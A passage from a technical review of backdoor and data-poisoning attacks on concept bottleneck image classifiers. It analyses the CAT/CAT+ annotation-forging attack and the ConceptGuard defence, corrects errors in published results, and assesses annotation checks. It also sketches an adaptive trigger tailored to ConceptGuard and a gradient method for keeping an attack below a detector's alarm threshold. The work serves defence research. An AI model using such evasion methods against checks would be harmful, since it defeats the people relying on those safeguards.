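The annotation-poisoning results weaken the first argument. Annotations protect the meaning of a concept only if they are correct, and CAT's attacker falsifies them. Still, the results do not show that CBMs are as easy to backdoor as prototype networks. CAT+ averaged an ASR of only 34% on birds with the trigger written into the concept layer, while the attacks on prototype networks worked from images. But Baniecki and Biecek's attacker could also fine-tune the model with a custom loss, which CAT's attacker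 cannot do.

The second argument is stronger against CAT, because a user who read the whole list should be suspicious of a bird with several bill shapes. However, an attacker with Baniecki and Biecek's level of access could try to train a soft CBM so that a patch shifts its concept values without moving any of them across 0.5, which could change the label without changing the list.

Neither argument applies well to models without human annotations. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that attackers could target the automatic generation and labelling of concepts. In a post-hoc model, altering the example images would be much like replacing bird prototypes with car parts. A developer who checked only the labels might not notice, judging by the bird classifier's 85.7% accuracy.

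## Defences against poisoned annotations

ConceptGuard is a defence against CAT and CAT+, which plant a backdoor by forging concept annotations and labels. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first defence designed for such attacks. The same three lead authors wrote the attack paper. ConceptGuard lowers the attack success rate in most of the defence paper's tests, but its mathematical guarantee covers none of the triggers tested. Simple checks of the training data would probably catch these attacks with much less computation.

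### How ConceptGuard works

ConceptGuard splits up the concept list so that no single label head sees the whole trigger:

1. Convert each concept's name into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the names into m clusters.
2. Make m copies of the training set. Each copy keeps all the photographs and class labels but only one cluster's annotations.
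3. Train a separate CBM on each copy.
4. For a new photograph, let each model vote for a class, and predict the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in the dataset's numbering wins.

Suppose each of the toy model's four concepts forms its own cluster, and the attacker has poisoned striped wing and long tail to produce class B. For a class A bird with the trigger, the models for those two concepts vote B and the other two still vote A. A wins the tie because it comes first. If the attacker had instead wanted class B birds to become A, the same tie would have made the attack succeed. The main tests probably used the first species, which wins every tie, as the target, since the undefended success rates are close to those for that species in the attack paper.

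The attribute names need some preparation. Lai and colleagues rewrote CUB's bird attributes as phrases such as "Bill shape is dagger" and had GPT-4 expand AwA's one-word animal attributes into sentences. They list three ways of converting names into numbers but don't say which one they used.

The ConceptGuard paper claims that its defence preserves interpretability, but the defence makes corrections less useful. A user who corrects one concept can change only one of the m votes that determine the label, so the label may stay wrong.

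### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee rests on the gap between the votes for the winning class and those for its closest rival. A corrupted cluster can take one vote from the winner and give it to the rival, which closes the gap by two. If the trigger corrupts k clusters, the winner y keeps at least N_y − k of its N_y votes, and a rival l has at most N_l + k. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

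k ≤ (N_y − max(N_l + t)) / 2

where the maximum is over all rivals, and t is 1 for a rival that would win a tie against y and 0 otherwise.

With six clusters and a unanimous vote, the right-hand side is 2.5, so the guarantee covers two corrupted clusters. It covers three if y is the first class, because that class wins all ties. Lai and colleagues used four clusters for birds. With a unanimous vote, the guarantee then covers only one corrupted cluster, or two if y is the first species.

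ConceptGuard states its guarantee in terms of trigger concepts instead of clusters. This is valid because each concept belongs to one cluster and can corrupt only that cluster. But the paper's triggers have 20 concepts for birds and 17 for animals. To cover them, ConceptGuard would need a unanimous vote and at least 40 clusters for birds or 34 for animals, which leaves fewer than three concepts per cluster.

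Lai and colleagues also write in the main text that every trigger concept falls into a different cluster, which is impossible for 20 concepts and four clusters. A long trigger could still be covered if all its concepts fell into one cluster, as might happen with a trigger made only of bill shapes. But CAT and CAT+ choose concepts by their statistical relation to the target class, not by name. If the four clusters were equal in size and the trigger concepts were chosen at random, a 20-concept trigger would reach all four more than 99% of the time. Lai and colleagues do not report which clusters their trigger concepts fell into.

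The paper defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the guarantee covers, but reports no values for it. By the paper's formula, it would be zero in every test, because the shortest trigger has 12 concepts and no test uses more than ten clusters. A refined version considers every possible set of corrupted clusters, but this would require choosing 20 clusters from only four, which is impossible.

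*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) offers a similar guarantee for text classifiers, protecting a prediction as long as the trigger's length stays within a threshold. A threshold of two or three is more useful for text, where a single word can be a trigger, than for concept lists with 20 forged entries.

### False labels reach every cluster

The proof also assumes that a cluster without trigger concepts produces the same model as clean data would. The main version of CAT breaks this assumption because it also changes the class labels, and ConceptGuard copies those false labels into every training set. At 10% injection on CUB, each of the four models learns from about 600 photographs of other birds labelled as the target species, even if its cluster contains no trigger concept. The proof therefore does not apply to this version of CAT, however short the trigger is. It could apply to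 the clean-label version, in which the attacker leaves the class labels unchanged.

The accuracy of the separate models fits this explanation. At 5% injection, all four bird models lose between 4.1 and 5.7 points on clean images, and all six animal models lose between 1.1 and 3.4. These losses don't prove the explanation, because the trigger probably reached most of the clusters anyway.

The guarantee also assumes that at test time the attacker changes only the trigger concepts, but an attacker who perturbs a photograph may shift concepts in every cluster at once.

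### Results at the main settings

Lai and colleagues tested ConceptGuard at a 5% injection rate, with four clusters for birds and six for animals. They describe the attack as a change to the concept list, so the attack success rates they report, like those in the attack paper, appear to come from writing the trigger into the concept layer.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR: undefended | ASR: ConceptGuard | Clean accuracy: undefended | Clean accuracy: ConceptGuard |
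|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | None | – | – | 81.65% | 83.03% |
| CUB | CAT | 44.66% | 11.55% | 78.01% | 78.75% |
| CUB | CAT+ | 89.68% | 17.16% | 78.66% | 78.56% |
| AwA | None | – | – | 90.46% | 91.30% |
| AwA | CAT | 48.24% | 13.68% | 87.86% | 91.20% |
| AwA | CAT+ | 63.81% | 9.24% | 88.32% | 91.21% |

These reductions are large, probably because each bird model covers only about five of the 20 trigger concepts, and shorter triggers work less well. In the attack paper, a five-concept CAT+ trigger had an ASR of only 28.40% at this injection rate. Accuracy without an attack rises slightly, as expected when averaging several separately trained networks. On birds, the false labels still lower the defended model's accuracy by more than four points.

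The last two accuracies for AwA are uncertain, because a separate breakdown of the same ensembles gives 90.20% and 90.21%.

Lai and colleagues present the bird results again in their 2026 attack paper, as those of a prototype with three to six clusters. The success rates are identical in both reports, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The prototype's clean accuracy under attack rises from 77–78% with three clusters to 80.43% with six.

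The attack paper gives two different success rates for CAT in this setting, 35.90% and 44.66%. They probably come from separate training runs, because the undefended bird model in the ConceptGuard paper has an accuracy of 81.65% before any attack, compared with 80.70% in the main attack experiments. If so, CAT's success rate can vary by about nine percentage points between runs, which makes small differences in the tables below hard to interpret.

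### Longer triggers and other cluster counts

On birds, ConceptGuard with four clusters changed the ASR as follows, with the undefended value first:

| Trigger concepts | CAT, 2% | CAT, 5% | CAT, 10% | CAT+, 2% | CAT+, 5% | CAT+, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.97 → 12.30 | 24.05 → 11.45 | 38.08 → 27.55 | 38.88 → 21.69 | 57.60 → 34.49 | 68.49 → 44.69 |
| 15 | 11.94 → 10.01 | 22.97 → 10.91 | 38.72 → 30.53 | 31.97 → 14.68 | 41.64 → 38.46 | 47.29 → 43.84 |
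| 17 | 25.07 → 3.94 | 46.69 → 16.66 | 61.28 → 20.32 | 49.22 → 31.94 | 58.31 → 38.88 | 71.20 → 31.21 |
| 20 | 30.33 → 15.29 | 44.66 → 11.55 | 60.48 → 38.50 | 72.36 → 11.78 | 89.68 → 17.16 | 92.40 → 34.21 |
| 23 | 20.42 → 23.28 | 32.48 → 25.56 | 47.02 → 48.20 | 87.40 → 22.38 | 91.71 → 42.37 | 86.90 → 40.49 |

The main CAT+ result for birds, an attack success rate of 17% at 5% injection, comes from the trigger length most favourable to the defence. At the other four lengths, the rate is 34 to 42%. At 10% injection, CAT+ still succeeds on about a third to nearly half of the birds. With 23 concepts, CAT does slightly better against the defended model than against the undefended one at two of the three injection rates.

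The number of clusters matters even more. In this table, one cluster means no defence:

| Clusters | CUB, 5%: CAT | CUB, 5%: CAT+ | CUB, 10%: CAT | CUB, 10%: CAT+ | AwA, 5%: CAT | AwA, 5%: CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.66% | 89.68% | 60.48% | 92.40% | 48.24% | 63.81% |
| 3 | 30.78% | 42.75% | 41.67% | 57.46% | 28.84% | 57.56% |
| 4 | 11.55% | 17.16% | 38.50% | 34.21% | 48.77% | 5.36% |
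| 5 | 25.95% | 16.64% | 29.55% | 28.24% | 10.54% | 67.54% |
| 6 | 23.84% | 20.12% | 29.55% | 28.78% | 13.68% | 9.24% |
| 7 | 15.41% | 24.50% | 23.70% | 49.01% | 17.71% | 5.66% |
| 8 | 17.70% | 30.92% | 35.27% | 51.72% | 9.90% | 5.87% |
| 9 | 15.23% | 25.35% | 24.13% | 31.35% | 7.49% | 9.96% |
| 10 | 10.22% | 19.33% | 25.87% | 43.93% | 3.73% | 5.15% |

On animals, four clusters almost eliminate CAT+ but do nothing against CAT, and five clusters do the reverse. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there is one, can't choose the best number in advance. Ten clusters work well on animals, but the compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of clusters, and on birds at 10% injection CAT+ still succeeds 43.93% of the time.

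### Errors in the results for other species

The ConceptGuard paper also reports results for 13 other target species, but its figures for undefended models are unreliable. The caption gives an injection rate of 5%, yet the undefended models' clean accuracies are identical to those Lai and colleagues had reported for 10%. The defended models' accuracies, about 80 to 81%, fit a rate of 5%. The undefended models in this comparison therefore probably had twice as much poisoned data as the defended ones.

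Nine of the 26 undefended success rates also belong to other species, and each one is higher than the correct value. For species 48, the paper gives CAT+ an undefended ASR of 95.11%, which is the attack paper's figure for species 52. The correct figure is 4.51%, well below the 22.14% listed with ConceptGuard. Correcting these entries changes the averages considerably:

| Mean ASR over 13 target species | CAT | CAT+ |
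|---|---|---|
| Undefended, as printed | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| Undefended, corrected from the attack paper | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| With ConceptGuard | 13.6% | 16.3% |

ConceptGuard still helps on average, although the difference in injection rates still skews the corrected comparison. The defended model has the higher attack success rate (ASR) in eight of the 26 cases, and in all eight the ASR without a defence was below 12%. The defence may raise the ASR in these cases because a long trigger can fill much of a small cluster, leaving that cluster's model with little genuine information about the bird.

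### An attack designed for ConceptGuard

Lai and colleagues used the same kinds of trigger against defended and undefended models and report no adaptive attack, though one looks straightforward to design. The concept names are normally public, so an attacker could run the clustering and then search for a short trigger within each cluster, such as five concepts in each of four clusters. Every label head would then receive a complete trigger made for it. If the target is the first species, two of the four votes are enough, because the target wins a tie with the correct species.

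Such a trigger might be more effective than an ordinary five-concept trigger, because each label head has only about 29 concepts and so less evidence against the false label. Measuring the difference would require an experiment. Pei and colleagues found that strong adaptive attacks easily broke earlier text defences that had no guarantee. ConceptGuard also has no guarantee against the triggers tested here.

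A developer could make this attack harder by assigning concepts to clusters at random and keeping the assignment secret. Lai and colleagues don't compare their clusters with random ones, so it is unclear whether grouping concepts by name helps.

### Why Neural Cleanse found nothing

Neural Cleanse examines a trained model instead of its training data. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the model predict that class. If an attacker has planted a backdoor with a small patch, the pattern for the target class should be unusually small. Its anomaly index measures how far each pattern's size is from the median, relative to the typical spread, and an index above 2 counts as suspicious.

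Lai and colleagues ran it on a bird model poisoned with CAT, using 20 trigger concepts, 10% injection and class 0 as the target. It flagged classes 16 and 44:

| Class | Pattern size | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 25,233 | 1.038 |
| 2 | 25,490 | 2.509 |
| 16 | 24,659 | 2.244 |
| 44 | 24,596 | 2.602 |

Class 2's index also exceeds 2, but its pattern is unusually large, which is not a sign of a backdoor. The sizes and indices imply a median of about 25,051, so even class 44's pattern is less than 2% smaller than the median. If the 200 sizes were normally distributed, four or five would fall at least two units below the median by chance, so the two flags are unremarkable false alarms. The target's pattern is slightly larger than the median.

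Lai and colleagues suggest that the forged rows escape notice because they resemble rare but valid birds. A simpler explanation is that CAT does not alter any photographs, so the model never learns a pixel pattern for Neural Cleanse to find. The test also has no controls. Testing an unpoisoned model would show how many classes Neural Cleanse flags when there is no backdoor, and testing a CBM with an ordinary patch backdoor would show whether it works on this architecture. One failure on one CAT model is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that standard defences fail.

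The obvious next step is to run the same search on the concept layer, for the smallest set of concept values that makes the label head predict each class. This would take little compute, since the search covers 116 values instead of a whole photograph. Lai and colleagues do not report trying it.

The smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction might not be the trigger. In the poisoned toy model, the trigger needs both a striped wing and a long tail, but removing the curved beak alone also changes the prediction from A to B. A developer would therefore need to compare each result with the species' real attributes. A short list of typical features would be harmless, but a list with three bill shapes would deserve a closer look.

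### Checking the annotations

In the usual version of CUB, a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same concept list. If the attacker forges annotations after that vote, the developer can detect the forgery by counting the different lists in each class, because a clean class has only one. At 5% injection, the target class would have about 300 forged rows based on photographs of many other species, but even a single altered row would show up. This check also works against the clean-label version of the attack, unless the attacker alters every photograph of the species in the same way.

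If the attacker poisons the annotations before the vote, the vote can remove the trigger only at injection rates below 0.5%, where the forged rows are a minority of the target class. At the tested rates, the vote would instead spread the trigger and replace many of the species' real attributes with those most common among the other birds. Comparing the resulting list with a field guide should reveal the problem.

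Lai and colleagues used individual annotations instead, for the 116 attributes that appear in at least 500 photographs. In such data, a row that differs from the rest of its class is not suspicious in itself, since Saralajew and colleagues' figures imply that about 20 entries per bird are disputed. A CAT trigger can add as many as 20 more differences, so many forged rows should still stand out, but so would some genuine rows that were annotated carelessly.

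Checking concepts together gives a clearer signal of poisoning than checking them one at a time. An attribute that barely passes the selection appears in about 4% of photographs. Two such attributes, if unrelated, would appear together in about 11 of the 6,000 training photographs. After poisoning at 10%, they would appear together in at least 600, nearly all with the same class label. An attacker could weaken this signal by choosing common attributes or by varying the trigger from row to row, though this might lower the success rate.

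A developer could also check the labels against the photographs by training an ordinary classifier on part of the data and using it to predict the species in the rest. At 10% injection, each of the other species loses only about three of its 30 photographs to the target class, so for most forged rows the classifier should predict the bird's true species with some confidence, contradicting the false label. This would not help against the clean-label version, where the labels are correct.

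These estimates come from arithmetic, not from experiments. They suggest that CAT's false-label version is easy to detect at the tested rates, even at 1%, where the target class would have two forged rows for every genuine one.

### Training that tolerates noisy annotations

Lai and colleagues argue that methods for handling accidental annotation errors may not stop deliberate poisoning. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) study noisy annotations in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use preference optimisation to address mislabelled concepts. Lai and colleagues do not test either method against CAT.

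Accidental errors tend to affect different concepts in different photographs, so many cancel out, whereas CAT repeats the same errors with the same false label. CAT also needs very few errors. At 5% injection, a 20-concept trigger changes at most 0.9% of the entries in the training set, while about 18% of individual annotations already disagree with the species' list. A method that estimates only the overall noise level would hardly detect the attack.

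The benefit of noise-tolerant training probably depends on how the poison reaches the label head. The concept predictor could learn to ignore the forged triggers, which should help in sequential training, where the label head learns from the predictor's outputs. This would not remove the backdoor in independent training, because the label head learns directly from the annotations.

Some noise-tolerant methods could make the poisoning worse. A method that trusts the majority within each class would keep the forged rows, because at 5% injection the target species has ten of them for every genuine one. Comparing each photograph's annotations with those of similar-looking birds is more promising, since forged rows are a small minority among those birds. Researchers could test this by running CAT+ against both 2025 methods and reporting results separately for joint, sequential and independent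 training.

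## What the concept layer shows a defender

Baniecki and Biecek expect backdoors to be easier to find in a CBM than in a prototype network, because a user can compare the model's named concepts with the image. This works only if the attack causes a wrong concept prediction and the user can tell that error from the model's ordinary mistakes.

Their experiments on prototype networks show how much the first condition depends on the attacker's aim. When the attacker tried to preserve the explanation, explanations for images with the trigger differed from the original model's only about 1.3 times as much as those for images without it. The ratio rose to about 26 when the attacker let the explanation change. Studying the prototypes in general did not reveal the backdoor, because the pictures that illustrate them contain no triggers. A developer who checks a CBM's concepts only on clean photographs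 would miss a backdoor for the same reason.

### Ordinary errors as cover

The joint bird model that Sinha and colleagues attacked gets 13% of its concepts wrong, or about 15 of 112 for an ordinary photograph. A successful erasure attack needs to change only one more concept. If errors were independent, the number per photograph would have a standard deviation of about 3.6, so an increase from 15 to 16 would not stand out.

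A user who checks ten entries at random would expect to find one or two natural errors and would have a 9% chance of checking the one the attacker changed. Even then, the user could not tell from the entry that an attacker had changed it. Erasure marks a concept that is present as "no", so an interface that lists only the concepts marked present would not show the changed entry.

An attack is harder to hide in a more accurate model. The joint model that Koh and colleagues trained gets 3.1% of its concepts wrong, or three to four per photograph. If an erasure attack changes one more, the attacker is responsible for about one in four or five of the wrong entries, compared with one in 16 for the weaker model. But the 3.1% error rate is measured against species-level annotations, and a user has only the photograph. By Saralajew and colleagues' figures, even a model that reproduced the species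 list perfectly would appear to that user to make around 20 mistakes.

In the joint knee model, confounding moves concept values by 0.57 on average, close to the normal root-mean-square error of 0.58, so a radiologist could easily mistake the attack for ordinary inaccuracy. Erasure succeeds only if it moves one value by more than 2, over three times the normal error. A radiologist who looked at that value would have a good chance of noticing the change, but they may have no reason to look at it.

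### An inspection test with three experts

Lai and colleagues tested whether people and a language model could spot CAT's poisoned data. They mixed 30 bird samples containing a concept trigger with 30 clean ones and asked three computer vision experts to identify the poisoned ones. GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that accepts images, did the same task three times.

They report the results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged samples that really were poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned samples that the inspector flagged. The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many samples each inspector flagged:

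| Inspector | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 51.7% | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 48.3% | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 48.3% | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, first result | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 43.3% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, second result | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 46.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, third result | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 48.3% | 0.652 |
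| Flagging everything | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 50.0% | 0.667 |

F1 is a poor measure here because an inspector who flags everything scores 0.667. The first expert flagged all but one sample and scored 0.674, while the third flagged almost none and scored 0.061, but neither could tell the two groups apart. GPT-4V flagged every clean sample all three times.

None of the six results is better than guessing, but the test is too small to rule out a modest ability. An inspector who gets 29 of 60 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 36% to 61%. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing would take about 200 independent judgements. Three experts looking at the same 60 samples do not provide that many independent judgements, because one difficult sample can mislead all of them.

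A more serious limitation is that the experts were told not to rely on the images or class labels. Comparing the concepts with the image is what is supposed to make a CBM easy to check. The test therefore shows only that these experts could not recognise a forged concept list by its internal patterns, and a user looking at the bird might still notice several false bill shapes.

The experts seem to have followed the instructions differently. The first said in an interview afterwards that they had focused on how the concepts related to the images. The third looked for unusual combinations of concepts and found small disruptions, but none consistent enough to use. The first also complained that much of the data was already mislabelled, which supports the idea that ordinary errors hide an attack.

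GPT-4V had a slightly different task. It received the image and the concept values and had to answer 1 if the sample was poisoned and 0 otherwise, with no explanation of what poisoning would look like. Its tendency to answer 1 may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as any inability to compare a bird image with a list of concepts. The result is also weak evidence about current models, which no published version of this test seems to include.

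A better test would show people who know birds the photograph, the concept list and the predicted species, and ask them to mark anything that looks wrong. Half the lists should come from attacked images and half from clean images, with the model's usual errors left in. The test should report false alarms separately, because the lists don't help a user who distrusts all of them.

### What each attack leaves on the list

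The attacks differ greatly in how many entries they change. Suppose the model reports 25 concepts as present in a bird photograph. If the average results reported so far apply to that bird, the changes would be roughly as follows:

| Attack | Predicted label | Change to the 25 reported concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Unchanged | The target disappears |
| Introduction | Unchanged | 8 appear and 2 disappear |
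| Confounding | Unchanged | Only about a fifth of the concepts on the old or new list appear on both |
| Changing the label while preserving the list | Wrong | None |
| Changing the label through a bypass | Wrong | None needed |
| Triggering a CAT backdoor with 20 concepts | Attacker's target | Up to 20 appear |

The first three rows use results for the undefended joint model. The label in those rows stays unchanged only if the attack works as intended. Erasure may also disturb concepts it doesn't target.

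Confounding should be easy to notice for anyone who reads the concept list, because the model no longer reports most of the bird's features. But the label is still correct, so a user who checks the species first may not read the list. Baniecki and Biecek also warn that people tend to look for evidence that an explanation is right and accept it when they find some. A user who finds a few true concepts on a confounded list might therefore accept the whole list.

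Attacks that change the label without changing the concept list most clearly contradict the claim that readable concepts expose an attack. Every true entry remains true, and checking the list carefully may even make the user more confident in the wrong species. The continuous concept values can still provide a clue if the developer displays them. In the toy model, the attack leaves every value within 0.01 of 0.5, which looks odd. An attack that uses a bypass doesn't leave this clue.

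A CAT backdoor is at the other extreme. To activate it from a photograph, Lai and colleagues trained an image generator to alter the picture so that the model predicts the trigger concepts. They report a success rate of 53.29% on birds with a CAT+ trigger. The altered photograph may look normal, but when the generator reproduces the trigger, the false concepts appear on the user's list. This case best fits the claim about CBMs, but the inspection test did not examine it.

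### Automatic checks

A program can check every concept prediction for every image, which few users would do. The program still has to distinguish attacks from ordinary errors, so its detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate on clean images.

The strictest check for the usual version of CUB would accept only the 200 concept lists that belong to real species. If concept errors were independent, an error rate of 3.1% would leave all 112 entries correct for only about 3% of clean photographs, so the check would reject nearly all of them. Real errors probably cluster in difficult photographs, so more lists would be fully correct, but the check would still be unusable.

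A less strict check computes which label the yes/no list supports and raises an alarm if the model predicts a different one. After the attack that moves the toy model's continuous values close to 0.5, the reported list still gives a score of 2.3, which supports label A. The model now predicts B, so the check catches the attack. It also catches the earlier confounding example, where the list supports B and the model predicts A. It misses the erasure of striped wing because the shorter list still supports A.

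This check catches every attack that changes the label but leaves the concept list unchanged, provided the clean photograph would have passed. It therefore offers the protection of hard concepts while letting the developer keep the soft predictions. However, it also raises false alarms. Saralajew and colleagues' joint models lost 4 to 6 percentage points of accuracy when a classifier on the yes/no values replaced the label head, so the two must disagree on at least that share of clean photographs, and probably more.

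The check also needs a trustworthy rule for turning lists into labels. If the developer trains that rule on data poisoned by CAT, it may learn the same backdoor. Basing the rule on a field guide or another independent description of each species would be safer.

**Checking rules among the concepts.** Some combinations of concepts are impossible or very unlikely. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2021), Melacci and colleagues turned logical rules about such combinations into mathematical constraints. They trained a multi-label classifier to satisfy these constraints and rejected inputs whose predictions broke them.

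Suppose every bird with a curved beak in the toy dataset also has a striped wing. A defender can measure how badly a prediction breaks this rule by multiplying the value for curved beak by one minus the value for striped wing. The original photograph gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. After an attack lowers striped wing from 0.6 to 0.4, the product is 0.54. An alarm threshold of 0.45 would flag only the attacked image.

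For real birds, a rule that allows only one bill shape would catch many CAT triggers, and a rule that requires at least one would catch some erasures. But an ordinary photograph may not show the bill, so the second rule would cause false alarms. The falling rule scores that Li and colleagues measured suggest that rules are more useful against stronger attacks. But these scores are averages, so they do not show what share of attacked lists a given threshold would catch.

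*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) describes a way to detect attacks on face recognition by comparing the predictions of two networks. Tao and colleagues identified the neurons in an ordinary network that respond to features such as the eyes and nose, then made an altered version in which those neurons had more influence and the others had less. The detector treated an image as an attack if the two networks recognised different people. Tao and colleagues reported 94% detection across seven kinds of attack, with false alarms on 9.91% of clean images.

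Those rates look less useful when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 images are attacks, the detector would catch 94 of them and raise about 9,900 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A bank might accept this if an alarm only meant taking a second photograph, but a hospital could not ask a radiologist to investigate every alarm.

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's internal activations. Defenders can fit probes at several layers and check whether they disagree. If an attack changes the prediction mainly in the later layers, an early probe might still detect an oval lemon while a late one detects a round tomato. The evidence for this is a few worked examples, without error rates. Some concepts become detectable only in later layers, so probes can also disagree on clean images.

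A defender can use linear probes to read concepts from an ordinary network, but a CBM seems to predict them more accurately. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird-classification network, the probes got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, three times as many as the joint CBM. On knee X-rays, the root-mean-square error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.54 for the CBM. A defender who relies on probes therefore has to distinguish an attack from a larger number of errors that occur without one.

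*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes ConceptLens, a framework that uses a separate pretrained image-text model, ALBEF, to measure whether an image still matches the concepts that should describe it. For a photograph of an airplane, the text might mention its wings and the sky. ConceptLens tracks how similar the image and text embeddings are, how strongly ALBEF predicts each concept, and which part of the image ALBEF attends to for each concept. The paper calls a change in these measurements compared with safe samples a concept shift.

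Chang and colleagues report that the method detects basic data-poisoning attacks well, and they also apply it to adversarial images. They point out that detection is not a defence. The method is attractive for a CBM because ALBEF analyses the image independently, so an attacker who falsifies the CBM's concepts must also contend with ALBEF's output. This check is less useful if the two models share a pretrained encoder, because a backdoor in that encoder could distort both outputs.

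An interpretable model does not necessarily detect unusual inputs by itself. PIP-Net, one of the prototype networks that Baniecki and Biecek attacked, is supposed to abstain when an image is unlike its training data. They gave bird photographs to versions trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, and these versions did not abstain on about 65% of the photographs.

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here reports both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for attacks on a complete CBM. The checks above are plausible, but their usefulness for CBMs is largely untested.

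### Attackers who know about the check

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that the detector built by Tao and colleagues failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. The 94% detection rate applied only to attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

Many checks share this weakness because they calculate an alarm score from the image, and an attacker can often compute the gradient of that score. If D(x′) is the alarm score for a perturbed image and τ is the threshold, the attacker can maximise

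(original attack loss) − μ · max(0, D(x′) − τ)

where μ sets how much avoiding the alarm matters. The second term is zero as long as the image would pass the check. When the score rises above τ, the gradient shows the attacker which pixel changes would bring it down again.

An attacker who knows the rule about curved beaks and striped wings can easily avoid it by lowering striped wing only to 0.49 and curved beak from 0.9 to 0.85. The rule's score is then 0.85 × 0.51 = 0.43, below the alarm threshold of 0.45. The model still predicts A with a score of 0.94, and the user's list no longer includes a striped wing. Melacci and colleagues likewise found their constraints most effective when the attacker did not know them.

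A check that returns only yes or no has no useful gradient, but this alone gives little protection. An attacker can optimise against a smooth approximation of the check and then test the result on the real one.

A check is more valuable when passing it forces the attacker to do something visible. Suppose the toy model must predict the label that its yes/no list supports. An attacker who wants B must then make the list support B, which takes at least two false entries even if the attacker knows about the check. The attacker could still choose the two entries that a user is least likely to question, so the defence depends on someone comparing the list with the photograph.

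A defender could use automatic checks to force the concept list to be consistent with the label and with itself, then have the user compare the list with the image. Neither check is enough alone, since a consistent list may describe the wrong bird. No one has properly tested the combination, and ordinary concept errors would make both checks less reliable.

### Correcting the concepts by hand

A user who finds a wrong concept value can correct it and rerun the label head. Koh and colleagues simulated this with an oracle that supplied the true values. On the knee X-rays, they replaced concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

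Bird classification took more work to improve. The researchers corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour fixed every wing-colour entry, but they still had to correct several groups to get a large improvement. They chose the groups at random, and many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. They also assumed that users never misidentify a feature and that all birds of a species share the same concepts, so the results are optimistic.

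These experiments corrected natural errors on clean images. Attacked images could be easier or harder to repair, depending on how the attacker changed the label. Suppose an attack moves the toy concepts to 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. All four reported entries are now wrong, and the score is −0.7, so the model predicts B. Correcting curved beak to 1 raises the score to 0.5 and restores A. Correcting long tail first raises it only to −0.4, so the user needs to correct another concept. Showing the most heavily weighted concepts first would therefore save effort, although an attacker might instead spread the changes over many concepts with small weights.

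Correction can fail even when the user supplies the right values. A joint knee model trained with a concept-loss weight of only 0.01 learned concept values that did not match the annotations well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased its error. On the same data, corrections helped less when the label head was linear. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, because the models were about equally accurate before correction.

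How well corrections work also depends on how the model represents its concepts. The bird models pass logits to the label head, so a user's "yes" has no obvious numerical value. The researchers used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed probabilities responded better to corrections, but its label error before correction was higher.

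If a backdoor's trigger consists of false concepts, correcting enough of them should remove the trigger. In the poisoned toy model, a bird with a curved beak and striped wing but no long tail gets the label B when the attacker adds a long tail to its concept list, and removing that entry restores A. But if the bird really has a long tail, the correct list contains the trigger, so a user who adds a long tail that the model missed would set off the backdoor. Correcting concepts also can't fix a wrong label if an attacker-controlled bypass determines that label.

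If the attacker has changed the label but kept the list accurate, there are no wrong entries to correct. Confirming correct entries can still help if the interface treats a confirmation as a new value. In the toy example with values of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51, the score is −0.15. Confirming the long tail sets its value to 1 and raises the score to about 0.1, which restores A. Confirming any one of the other three entries would also restore A. An interface that lets users edit only the entries they disagree with would lose this protection.
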